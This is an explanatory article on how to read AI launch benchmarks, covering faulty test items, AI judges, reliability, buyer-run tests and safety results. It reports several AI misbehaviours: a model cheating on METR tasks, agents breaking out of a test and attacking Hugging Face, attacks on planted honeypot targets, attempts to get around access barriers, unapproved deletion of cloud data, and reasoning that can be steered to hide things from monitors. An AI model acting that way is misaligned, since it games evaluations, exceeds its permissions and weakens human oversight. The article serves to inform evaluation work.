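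### Whether to trust OpenAI's audit

OpenAI ran both audits itself, and it sells coding models that compete on these benchmarks. It also stood to gain if SWE-bench Pro was dropped. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro in the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, GPT-5.5's index score rose from 65 to 76, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 73 and just behind Claude Fable 5 at 77.

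Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have rechecked its verdicts on individual SWE-bench Pro tasks, but other evidence supports the general finding. Datacurve, which makes DeepSWE, took 30 random tasks from each of the two benchmarks and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. An AI judge assessed whether the solutions worked. VentureBeat reports that the SWE-bench Pro graders rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. Datacurve was comparing a rival's product with its own, and its judge can also make mistakes.

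If a grader rejects 24% of correct work, even a perfect model can score at most 76%. By OpenAI's counts, a model that passed every sound task and every lenient one would score 75% to 77%. Datacurve sampled only 30 tasks, so the close match is partly luck, but the two companies found similar limits using different methods.

Wang and colleagues also audited all 731 tasks, using Claude Opus 4.7, a model from one of OpenAI's competitors. They found major faults in 11.6% of the tasks and minor ones in 19.4%. They defined a minor fault as one that a capable developer could work around with some effort. OpenAI's figure of 30% is therefore plausible if "broken" includes minor faults, but it looks high if "broken" means impossible to solve.

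Scale AI does not appear to have replied publicly to the audit. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* contains a possible defense, since it criticizes other benchmarks for removing ambiguous or underspecified issues. Keeping such issues is reasonable because real requests are often ambiguous. But a programmer at work can ask what the client meant, and a hidden test that accepts only one interpretation mostly rewards guessing. Scale AI had fixed some faults before the audit. In February it removed outdated tests, including some that required the year to be 2025, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*.

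The six coding rows in OpenAI's September table for GPT-6 Astra include neither SWE-bench Verified nor SWE-bench Pro.

### The errors in FrontierMath

Expert mathematicians review every FrontierMath problem. When Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed a second time, it found errors in about 5% of the problems. Later, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems but assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. An AI-assisted review then flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by 11 May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*.

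Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, released on 12 June, addresses errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. It corrects 135 problems and removes 12, leaving 338.

The earlier estimates of the error rate were far too low partly because every model fails a problem with a wrong answer key, just as it would fail a very hard one. Epoch AI had calculated that about 20% of the problems were probably too hard for the models of the time, after allowing 10% for errors. Since 42% of the problems had errors, much of that apparent difficulty may have come from mistakes in the benchmark.

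Scores rose after the correction, while the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's announcements. That is expected, because every model that solves a problem loses the same point if the answer key is wrong. Older claims about which model led on FrontierMath are therefore probably more reliable than older claims about how much mathematics the models could do. Astra's 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, is also not comparable with scores from before June.

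If an AI model reviewing a benchmark flags a problem as faulty because its own answer differs from the answer key, and the benchmark's owner accepts the model's answer too readily, the corrected test will favor that model and others like it. To guard against this, Epoch AI planned a full human review of the flagged problems before publishing new scores.

### An automated audit of 168 benchmarks

Wang and colleagues wanted a method that would work on any benchmark. They selected benchmarks that appeared in at least two of five launch reports, including those for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and added others from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. In total, they audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks.

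For each task, one AI agent gathers the instructions, files, tests and reference answer. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, estimates how five experienced people in the field would do if given only the instructions. If most of them could not reliably produce work that the grader accepts, the task counts as faulty. A hard task with clear instructions does not. In a more detailed version of the audit, the agent also reads records of models attempting the task.

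The basic audit found major faults in 25.7% of tasks. The rate was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%), and highest in medicine (41.5%) and in safety and alignment (42.2%), where grading is often more complicated. The benchmarks that developers cite at launches also vary widely:

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Tasks with a major fault |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 2.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 4.2% |
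| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 5.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 11.6% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 369 | 16.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 500 | 27.4% |
| GDPval | 220 | 36.4% |

These rates are estimates. Human reviewers checked 56 of the major findings and agreed fully with 73% and at least partly with 91%. The tool also misses faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 independently fixed 21 faults, and the detailed audit had found 14 of them. On SWE-bench Verified, the basic audit found major faults in 21 tasks, fewer than the 82 that OpenAI's engineers found in just part of the benchmark.

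Even a low rate of faulty questions matters when scores are high. GPT-6 Astra missed only about eight of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, and the audit found major faults in five. Astra's lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash is between one and two questions, so a couple of wrong answer keys could have produced it.

To see whether faults change rankings, Wang and colleagues removed the tasks flagged by the detailed audit from public leaderboards. Scores rose by an average of 9.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 on Terminal-Bench 2. The top three on SWE-bench Verified stayed the same, but one system further down rose eight places and another fell eight. When they removed only the tasks with major faults, most systems moved by no more than two places.

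The eight-place moves matter less than they seem to, because the systems in places 7 to 15 after the change were all within half a point of one another, so chance could easily reorder them. Scores would also rise if the auditor tended to flag tasks that models had failed. Wang and colleagues tested for this and found that the auditor had also flagged many tasks that models had passed, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

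An audit of this kind costs about $0.60 per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark with 500 tasks, so the owner of a popular benchmark can easily afford one. But a developer could misuse the results by removing only the faulty tasks its own model failed. To prevent this, whoever removes the tasks has to choose them without looking at any model's score and remove them for every model.

### AI judges

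Many tasks have no single correct answer that a program can check, so testers have an AI model grade the work. Wang and colleagues cite research in which strong AI judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on open-ended chat answers. They also cite evidence that an answer's position, its length and the order of the grading criteria affect the judges' decisions.

Random mistakes by a judge mostly shrink the gaps between models, but a biased judge can create a gap between equally good models. Suppose two models each solve 70% of the tasks, and the judge accepts 20% of one model's wrong answers but only 10% of the other's. The first model then leads by 3 points.

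A model used as a judge may favor answers that resemble its own, which would bias the scores. When OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to grade HealthBench Professional, the judge was related to two of the models in the comparison. It was also older than Astra and might miss errors that a stronger model would catch. This doesn't show that the scores were biased, but OpenAI could have tested for bias by repeating the grading with another company's model and having doctors check a sample of the verdicts.

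Scores can be uncertain even when people grade the answers. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a two-day meeting at Harvard where mathematicians graded AI-written proofs. They accepted proofs with minor, easily repaired flaws, but some proofs were borderline, which left the final scores slightly uncertain.

In mathematics, software can sometimes replace the judge. Epoch AI built a set of 68 problems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The remaining risk is that a problem was mistranslated into Lean, so that a valid proof proves the wrong statement. AI translated 18 of the 68 problems, and Epoch AI warns that some of those translations may contain errors.

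### Credit without doing the task

A grader can also give credit when the model hasn't done the task as intended. METR (2026), a research organization that tests frontier models, encountered this with GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR gives models software tasks that take a skilled person different amounts of time, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

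Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what Sol can do. Counting cheating as failure may make the figure too low, because Sol might have completed some of the tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the cheating attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. It would also bias the figure upward if Sol tends to cheat on tasks it can't solve, because those failures wouldn't be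 counted.

The results are so far apart partly because the test has few very long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the suite has over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. An estimate of 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, extrapolates far beyond anything METR tested, and different outcomes on a few long tasks can change it greatly.

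METR instead had to judge Sol's ability from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this review was meant to protect confidential information and changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on non-public information.

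Transformer reported that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under METR's standard rule. If METR had counted the cheating as success, Sol would have been far ahead of Opus 4.6. METR also believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

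## Judge what the score says about real work

A model can legitimately pass a sound test and still be poor at the work the test is meant to represent. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability people claim it measures. A written driving exam can be a valid measure of whether people know the rules of the road but a poor measure of whether they can park.

GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1% on the 113 programming tasks in DeepSWE. If those tasks are typical of their kind, Astra would probably solve about three quarters of similar ones. The broader claim that Astra writes software well also assumes that the graders check everything that matters in software, or that models which satisfy the graders are also good at the rest, such as working out what a client wants and writing code that others can maintain. OpenAI went further and called Astra the world's most intelligent model. A launch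 table could establish that only if its benchmarks covered the main parts of intelligence in sensible proportions. The scores can't confirm that they do, because that depends on what people mean by intelligence.

### How benchmark authors support their claims

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) checked how often benchmark authors give evidence for construct validity. The researchers narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. A team of 29 experts then answered a fixed set of questions about each paper.

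Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 53% of the papers gave some evidence of construct validity, 31% compared the test with a more realistic setting, and only 16% used statistical tests or error estimates to compare models.

The choice of tasks can limit a test in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will handle large numbers.

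The percentages are approximate because two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The papers date from 2018 to 2024, and most of the tests in the Astra table are newer. A benchmark without published evidence of validity may still be valid, but its users have to find the evidence elsewhere, for example by comparing scores with results from real work.

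### Whether maintainers would accept the code

One way to check a coding benchmark against real work is to show the solutions to the people who maintain the software. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified tasks, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's automated tests. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each fix.

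The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had already adopted all of them. METR treated this as the best achievable result and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% acceptance gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points lower on average than the models' benchmark scores. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' fixes that passed the tests. The rejected fixes had poor style or ignored the project's standards, broke other code, or didn't fix the bug.

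The gap can also affect comparisons between rivals. GPT-5's fixes had substantially more code quality problems than those of Anthropic's models. Two models could therefore solve the same number of tasks while one left programmers with much more to clean up.

METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't do acceptable work. Each had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises. Better prompts might also have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is a year older than GPT-6 Astra, so the size of the gap may be quite different now.

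Acceptance by a maintainer is an imperfect standard too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 accepted fixes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Nine produced no significant gain or made the main workload slower.

### More code, but fewer extra releases

Even good code is only part of a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. A comparison with apparent non-users from the same year would have been less reliable, because many of them were probably using AI privately.

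Developers record their work in small batches called commits. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects they worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases by 30%.

The contrast between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair, because the 30% excludes agents that work alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for those agents, since they can't release software directly. The other tools raised commits by 140% and releases by 30%, which is a fairer comparison but still a steep drop.

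Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the work people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instant, the team can finish projects at most twice as fast. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage.

The study wasn't a randomized experiment, so some of the measured gain could come from developers adopting tools just as they get busier. The researchers checked for this and found no difference in trends before adoption. They couldn't observe most software that companies write for internal use, and a count of releases doesn't measure how much each release contains. Their results also combine many tools and models from 2022 to 2026, so a buyer can't use them to estimate how much more Astra would help than Claude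 Fable 5.1. The results do suggest that an increase in coding score will usually bring a smaller increase in finished software.

### Research projects with no answer key

Most benchmarks for AI research give the model a number to improve, such as the accuracy of a small model it has to train. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested work that has no such number. The team took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, extra computing power for experiments, and web access. It couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't public. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers.

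The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses, similar to those of the original authors, but dismissed them based on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers criticized the design, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

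The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But in dozens of rounds, the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance either. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and got similar results. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and the study didn't test Astra or any Claude Fable model. It is more useful for showing which skills a test with a fixed target doesn't measure, especially judging whether a result is good enough and knowing when to start again.

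### FrontierMath and the Erdős problems

Astra solved 40 of 41 problems on FrontierMath Tier 4, all of which have known answers. It did far worse on Epoch AI's 68 Lean problems, which are conjectures that nobody had settled, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Astra solved two of the 68 (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

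In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

Lean makes the result trustworthy but the task harder, because a model might find a correct argument and run out of money while translating it into Lean. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points. The proof was 18 pages long, but its Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The 3% may therefore understate Astra's mathematical ability by a lot.

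The budget also affected the score. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time of the test, so Epoch AI's software used Sol's prices, which were about half as high. Astra could therefore spend more than intended. It solved a third problem at a true cost of $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom left that solution out of the score.

Astra solved two problems and Fable 5.1 solved none, but the benchmark run alone is weak evidence that Astra is better at this kind of mathematics, since the exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.5. Further attempts help to rule out luck on Astra's side, because it solved both problems again every time it tried, ten out of ten attempts in total. Fable 5.1 had only one attempt at each problem, and if it had a 50% chance of solving each, it would have missed both a quarter of the time.

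With more money and more attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of them had been solved by 29 October, many in the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Those solutions don't count toward any model's score because they came from outside the fixed-budget test.

Announcements of solved problems are hard to judge without expert review and a count of failed attempts. In August, OpenAI published ten new results by Astra in mathematics and computer science, with Lean proofs. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that mathematicians still had to check the Lean translations and judge whether the results mattered. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* adds that OpenAI admitted to unsuccessful attempts on other major problems but didn't say how many. Without that number, readers can't tell whether Astra succeeded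 in ten of 12 attempts or ten of 1,000.

The announcements also don't show that only Astra could have proved these results. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, both Sol and Fable later proved one of them in their ordinary chat interfaces. Part of OpenAI's achievement was therefore posing the question to a model, though Sol and Fable may have benefited from knowing that a proof existed.

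So Astra can solve nearly any problem like those in FrontierMath Tier 4, and occasionally a problem that specialists have failed to solve for decades. Neither test measures how well it chooses problems, though Adamczewski and Bloom note that in much of research mathematics, finding the right question is harder than answering it.

### Why an average hides reliability

Suppose two models score 80% on a benchmark with 100 types of task. The first always succeeds on 80 types and always fails on the other 20, while the second has an 80% chance of success on every task. A company can learn which tasks the first model does reliably and trust it with those, but has to check everything the second model does.

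Astra's repeated attempts at the Erdős problems show both patterns:

| Erdős problem | Attempts | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 | 6 |
| 126 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 548 | 3 | 1 |
| 571 | 3 | 1 |

Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 other problems and solved none. An average over all attempts would not show that Astra solved two problems reliably, three inconsistently and the rest not at all.

Partial credit can hide unreliability too. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) tested models on 615 questions from business school cases and graded the answers against a checklist of points that a good answer should cover. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 88.4% of the available credit but covered every point on only 49.6% of the questions. GPT-5.4 scored 87.2% and 47.6%. Drops this large are to be expected, because a model that has an 88% chance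 of covering each of five or six independent points will cover all of them about half the time. Patel and colleagues consider partial credit the fairer measure for open-ended questions, where a good answer may not need every point. The lower figure matters more for a tax return or a safety inspection.

Reliability also affects how much time a model saves. Suppose a person needs 60 minutes to do a job and 20 minutes to check a model's attempt, and redoes every failed job from scratch. If the model succeeds half the time, the person spends an average of 50 minutes per job, saving only 10. At a 90% success rate, the average falls to 26 minutes. If checking takes as long as doing the work, the model saves no time at any success rate.

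### User reports on GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra had excellent benchmark scores in November 2026, but most of the user reactions collected by the newsletter thezvi were negative. The model matched Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and scored 41% on Ember-0, a robotics benchmark where the previous best was 20%. The newsletter describes it as having "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", and says it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants.

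Every, a company with a 30-person team, tried the model on its own work before release. It reported that nobody on the team loved the model and that no one who tried it switched back to it. The team found it worse at writing and said it stopped too soon when asked to build software from start to finish. Other users were enthusiastic, particularly about mathematics and other hard technical problems. One had spent two months on a mathematics project with Claude Opus 5.5 and said Astra finished it.

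These reports are weak evidence about how good the model is. People with strong opinions are more likely to post them. The users knew which model they were using and gave it different tasks, and many were used to Claude. Some reports also conflict. One user found the model much stronger than Claude at writing clearly, while Every called it a step back for writing. A third said it was unusable at first but good after an update, so even reports from the same month may describe different versions.

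They are still worth reading for hints about what the benchmarks don't cover. Most test tasks come with complete instructions, so a model can score well on them without being good at guessing what someone meant. The newsletter also suggests that Astra may be good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. If so, AI graders would score it too highly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do to make the models "nice to work with." His admission counts for more than an anonymous complaint because he had every reason to praise the product.

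### The case for benchmarks

Despite these gaps, benchmark scores carry information about ability. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which would be unlikely if each test measured only skills specific to it. This is also why a composite index can summarize many scores reasonably well in one number. But much of the agreement between scores comes from comparing models of different ages, since newer models are better at nearly everything. That agreement is less helpful for choosing between two leading models released in the same month, such as GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose order on Epoch AI's index depends on the field.

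Rising scores have also come before real achievements. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, AI systems still found high school mathematics challenging in mid-2024. GPT-5.2 Pro later raised the top score on FrontierMath Tier 4 from 19% to 31%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The disproof of Erdős's distance conjecture followed in May 2026. In July, a mathematician published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, and credited Claude Fable 5 with finding it. Both results would have surprised someone who had dismissed the rising scores as memorization.

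Some critics reject any inference from benchmark scores to intelligence. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) argues that contamination, faulty tests and tuning for benchmarks undermine scores as evidence of general ability. It invokes Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. This is a serious objection to many launch tables, but it is less convincing for open problems, because a model can't memorize a proof that doesn't exist yet. Solving open problems doesn't establish general intelligence either, however, and Landgrebe and Smith's main argument is about unpredictable environments, which mathematics hardly tests.

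In METR's study of software fixes, maintainers accepted far more of the fixes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet than of those by the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so part of the rise in test scores reflected more useful code. METR estimates that acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the scores, though the estimate depends on which models are included.

### How a buyer can build a private test

A buyer can avoid much of the uncertainty about construct validity by testing models on its own work. The best source of tasks is a random sample of recent jobs, because employees who pick tasks from memory tend to choose unusual or impressive ones. If a law firm mostly reviews leases, most of its test tasks should be lease reviews.

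The people who would normally approve the work should grade it without knowing which model produced it, and they should agree on what counts as acceptable before they see any results. Mixing in some past work by employees, as METR did, also helps. If the graders accept only 70% of that work, a model that scores 65% is doing better than it seems. Each model should run with the tools, effort setting and safeguards the company would actually use, and the company should record the cost and checking time for each task. It should also keep the tasks off the web so it can reuse them for the next launch.

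The number of tasks a buyer needs depends on how often the two models' results differ. If $d$ is the share of tasks on which exactly one model succeeds, the buyer needs about $785d$ tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points at the usual 0.05 significance threshold. For the same $d$, detecting a gap of 20 points takes a quarter as many tasks.

| Share of tasks with different results | Tasks needed for a 10-point gap | Tasks needed for a 20-point gap |
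|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 40 |
| 30% | 240 | 60 |
| 40% | 310 | 80 |

A pilot with about 40 tasks gives a rough estimate of $d$. Both models must attempt the same tasks. If each got its own set, the buyer would need around 360 tasks per model to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one.

Grading takes the most time. At 10 minutes per answer, grading two models on 240 tasks takes 80 hours. A small company may prefer to grade 60 tasks, though it can then reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more. It can also run 20 of those tasks five times each to see whether a model succeeds consistently.

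The 2-point margin that Huang uses is a default for cases where the cost of switching is unknown. A buyer can estimate that cost and set its own margin before testing. If a company has no model yet and both candidates cost the same, it can choose the one with the higher score, even if the gap could be due to chance. A company that would have to retrain 200 employees and rewrite its software to switch should ask for much stronger evidence.

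## Read the safety results beside the capability scores

A private test shows how well a model does the buyer's own work. It is less likely to show what the model does when it can't finish a job by permitted means, or how easily an outsider could make it act against its user. Developers put most of their evidence on these questions in the system card, not the launch table.

A high capability score can also be a warning, which is one reason to read the two together. OpenAI's launch page presents Astra's perfect score on the original ExploitBench as a success. Four weeks earlier, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) had warned that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on which abilities need extra protection. The warning was based on new coding and cybersecurity test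 results, together with expert assessments. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) later reported that Astra did meet that level. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of hardened systems and build working exploits for them, with no need for human direction along the way.

Low cost can also be a safety warning. OpenAI promoted GPT-6.2 Astra in November mainly on price. Two weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both took over the target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. That 61% saving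 would benefit customers, but it would also benefit an attacker who had found a way around the safeguards.

Those figures don't estimate the cost of a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect performance in public deployment.

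Safeguards also change what customers receive. The public version of Astra refuses to write exploits and runs under checks for unauthorized activity. In ChatGPT and Codex, these checks can pause a task until the user reviews it, and in the API they stop the task. OpenAI admits that they sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work. A score measured without the checks doesn't reflect those interruptions.

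A ranking by capability alone also rewards speed. A developer that spends an extra month on safety tests loses places to one that doesn't, and the leaderboard doesn't show what the tests found. OpenAI paused its largest training run in August while it put new security requirements in place, and restarted it on the 28th. Meta held back the max version of Muse Spark 1.3 for safety testing.

### Four things to look for

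To compare models usefully, a reader needs to know what harm each model could do, how well it resists misuse, whether it stays within its instructions, and whether the version tested is the one on sale. Testers should turn the safeguards off when measuring dangerous abilities, because those tests estimate what could happen if the safeguards failed, but leave them on when measuring how well the product resists misuse.

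One kind of misuse is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for such weaknesses, tried 1,810 known attacks on Astra with safeguards enabled. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an estimated 8.5% chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for Sol. In OpenAI's own test, which was scored per attempt, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. If an attacker has a 0.21% chance on each try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 tries is 3.1%. The two tests use different attacks, so their results needn't match, but the per-attempt figure understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

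A safety test can also favor a new model over an older one if its prompts were chosen because the older one failed them. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, by having other models attack earlier GPT models. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, and 40 of those failures are the same. On a test made from the old model's 100 failures, the old model fails every time and the new one fails 40 times, so the new one looks 60% safer. OpenAI warns that the older models' low scores are expected for this reason. It also had half of the prompts written by an attacker that wasn't used in Astra's training, which guards against Astra having trained on them but doesn't remove the bias from choosing prompts that beat its predecessors.

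The version tested matters because outside testers often work before the release. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, after the Zero Energy results came out, OpenAI pointed out that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version had stricter safeguards. This difference matters for the risk from ordinary users, but much less for the risk from someone who steals the model or defeats its safeguards.

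### Astra's alignment rows

OpenAI introduced Astra as the world's most aligned model. The launch table has six rows on alignment, and lower is better in all of them except, apparently, Impossible ExploitGym:

| Row | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use safety | 2.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Computer use safety, with Auto-review | 1.8% | 4.3% | – |
| Circumvention | 0.00% | 0.29% | – |
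| ExploitGym honeypot | 0.0% | 48.2% | – |
| Impossible ExploitGym | 100.0% | – | – |
| Hallucination | 4.2% | 12.2% | – |

Only three of the 24 cells for rivals have a score, and all three are in the first row, where Claude Opus 5 has 11.5% and Claude Fable 5 has 18.3%. The table's only evidence for the claim to lead the world is therefore a single test, which OpenAI wrote. OpenAI took some care with it, running every model in the same simple harness without the extra protections of its own products, and it acknowledges that the companies' built-in safeguards and computer tools still differ. Astra's 7.1-point lead over Fable 5.1 is reasonable evidence of more careful computer use, but it doesn't show how the Claude models would behave on the other five rows.

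Astra's lead over Sol shrinks when both models have the protections that customers normally get. With Auto-review, in which a second model can block risky actions, the gap falls from 19.6 points to 2.5. In a related test in OpenAI's system card, Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase, 18.8% of the time and Astra 3.4%. When OpenAI gave the models its default policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%, which narrowed the gap from 15.4 points to 5.0.

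OpenAI ran a honeypot test after an incident in July, when its agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The honeypot test used some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, where a model proves it has broken into a program by retrieving a hidden text called a flag. OpenAI planted a second flag in nearby software that the model had no permission to attack, such as an internal server for Python packages. Getting that flag took effort, but less than solving the assigned problem. Sol, running without production safeguards, often attacked the planted software. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

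The launch table gives Sol's rate as 48.2%, but the system card gives 55.4% at maximum effort. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. The table uses each model's best result at any effort level, which on this test would be its lowest rate, so this method probably helped Sol.

The system card also helps in estimating the number of runs, which the launch page omits, because a rate of 1.3% requires at least 75. By the rule for perfect scores, Astra's true rate of attacking the planted software is then probably below 4%. This estimate assumes that the runs were independent, and all of them involved just two planted services. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. OpenAI also said in the update that it hadn't built training exercises to match this test, though it penalizes cheating and unauthorized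 actions in training generally.

OpenAI left a less flattering result out of the table. In a test of whether models respect barriers such as an "access denied" message, Astra looked for a way around them in 19% of runs at maximum effort, compared with 64% for Sol. The improvement is large, and most of these situations had low stakes. But Astra scores zero in both rows of the table that measure going around restrictions or attacking unauthorized targets, so a reader wouldn't learn from the table that it sometimes fails a similar test.

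Perhaps the best evidence for OpenAI's claim comes from a test that isn't in the table. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex and had both models redo the last step in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without approval, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The paired comparison gives a $z$ of 3.8 if no task was flagged for both models, and a larger one if any were, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The tasks are also closer to ordinary work than a hacking challenge is. However, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

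### The missing row

A monitor of this kind reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts, so the monitor works best if that reasoning is honest and complete. OpenAI calls this property monitorability and found that it had declined in Astra. The launch page mentions the decline in a paragraph, but the table has no row for it. Astra beats Sol in all 38 rows where both have a score, and a row for monitorability would have been the only exception.

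One candidate for such a row is a test of how well a model can control its written reasoning on request. A model that can do this easily could also hide things from a monitor, so a low score is better. In reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the correct answer.

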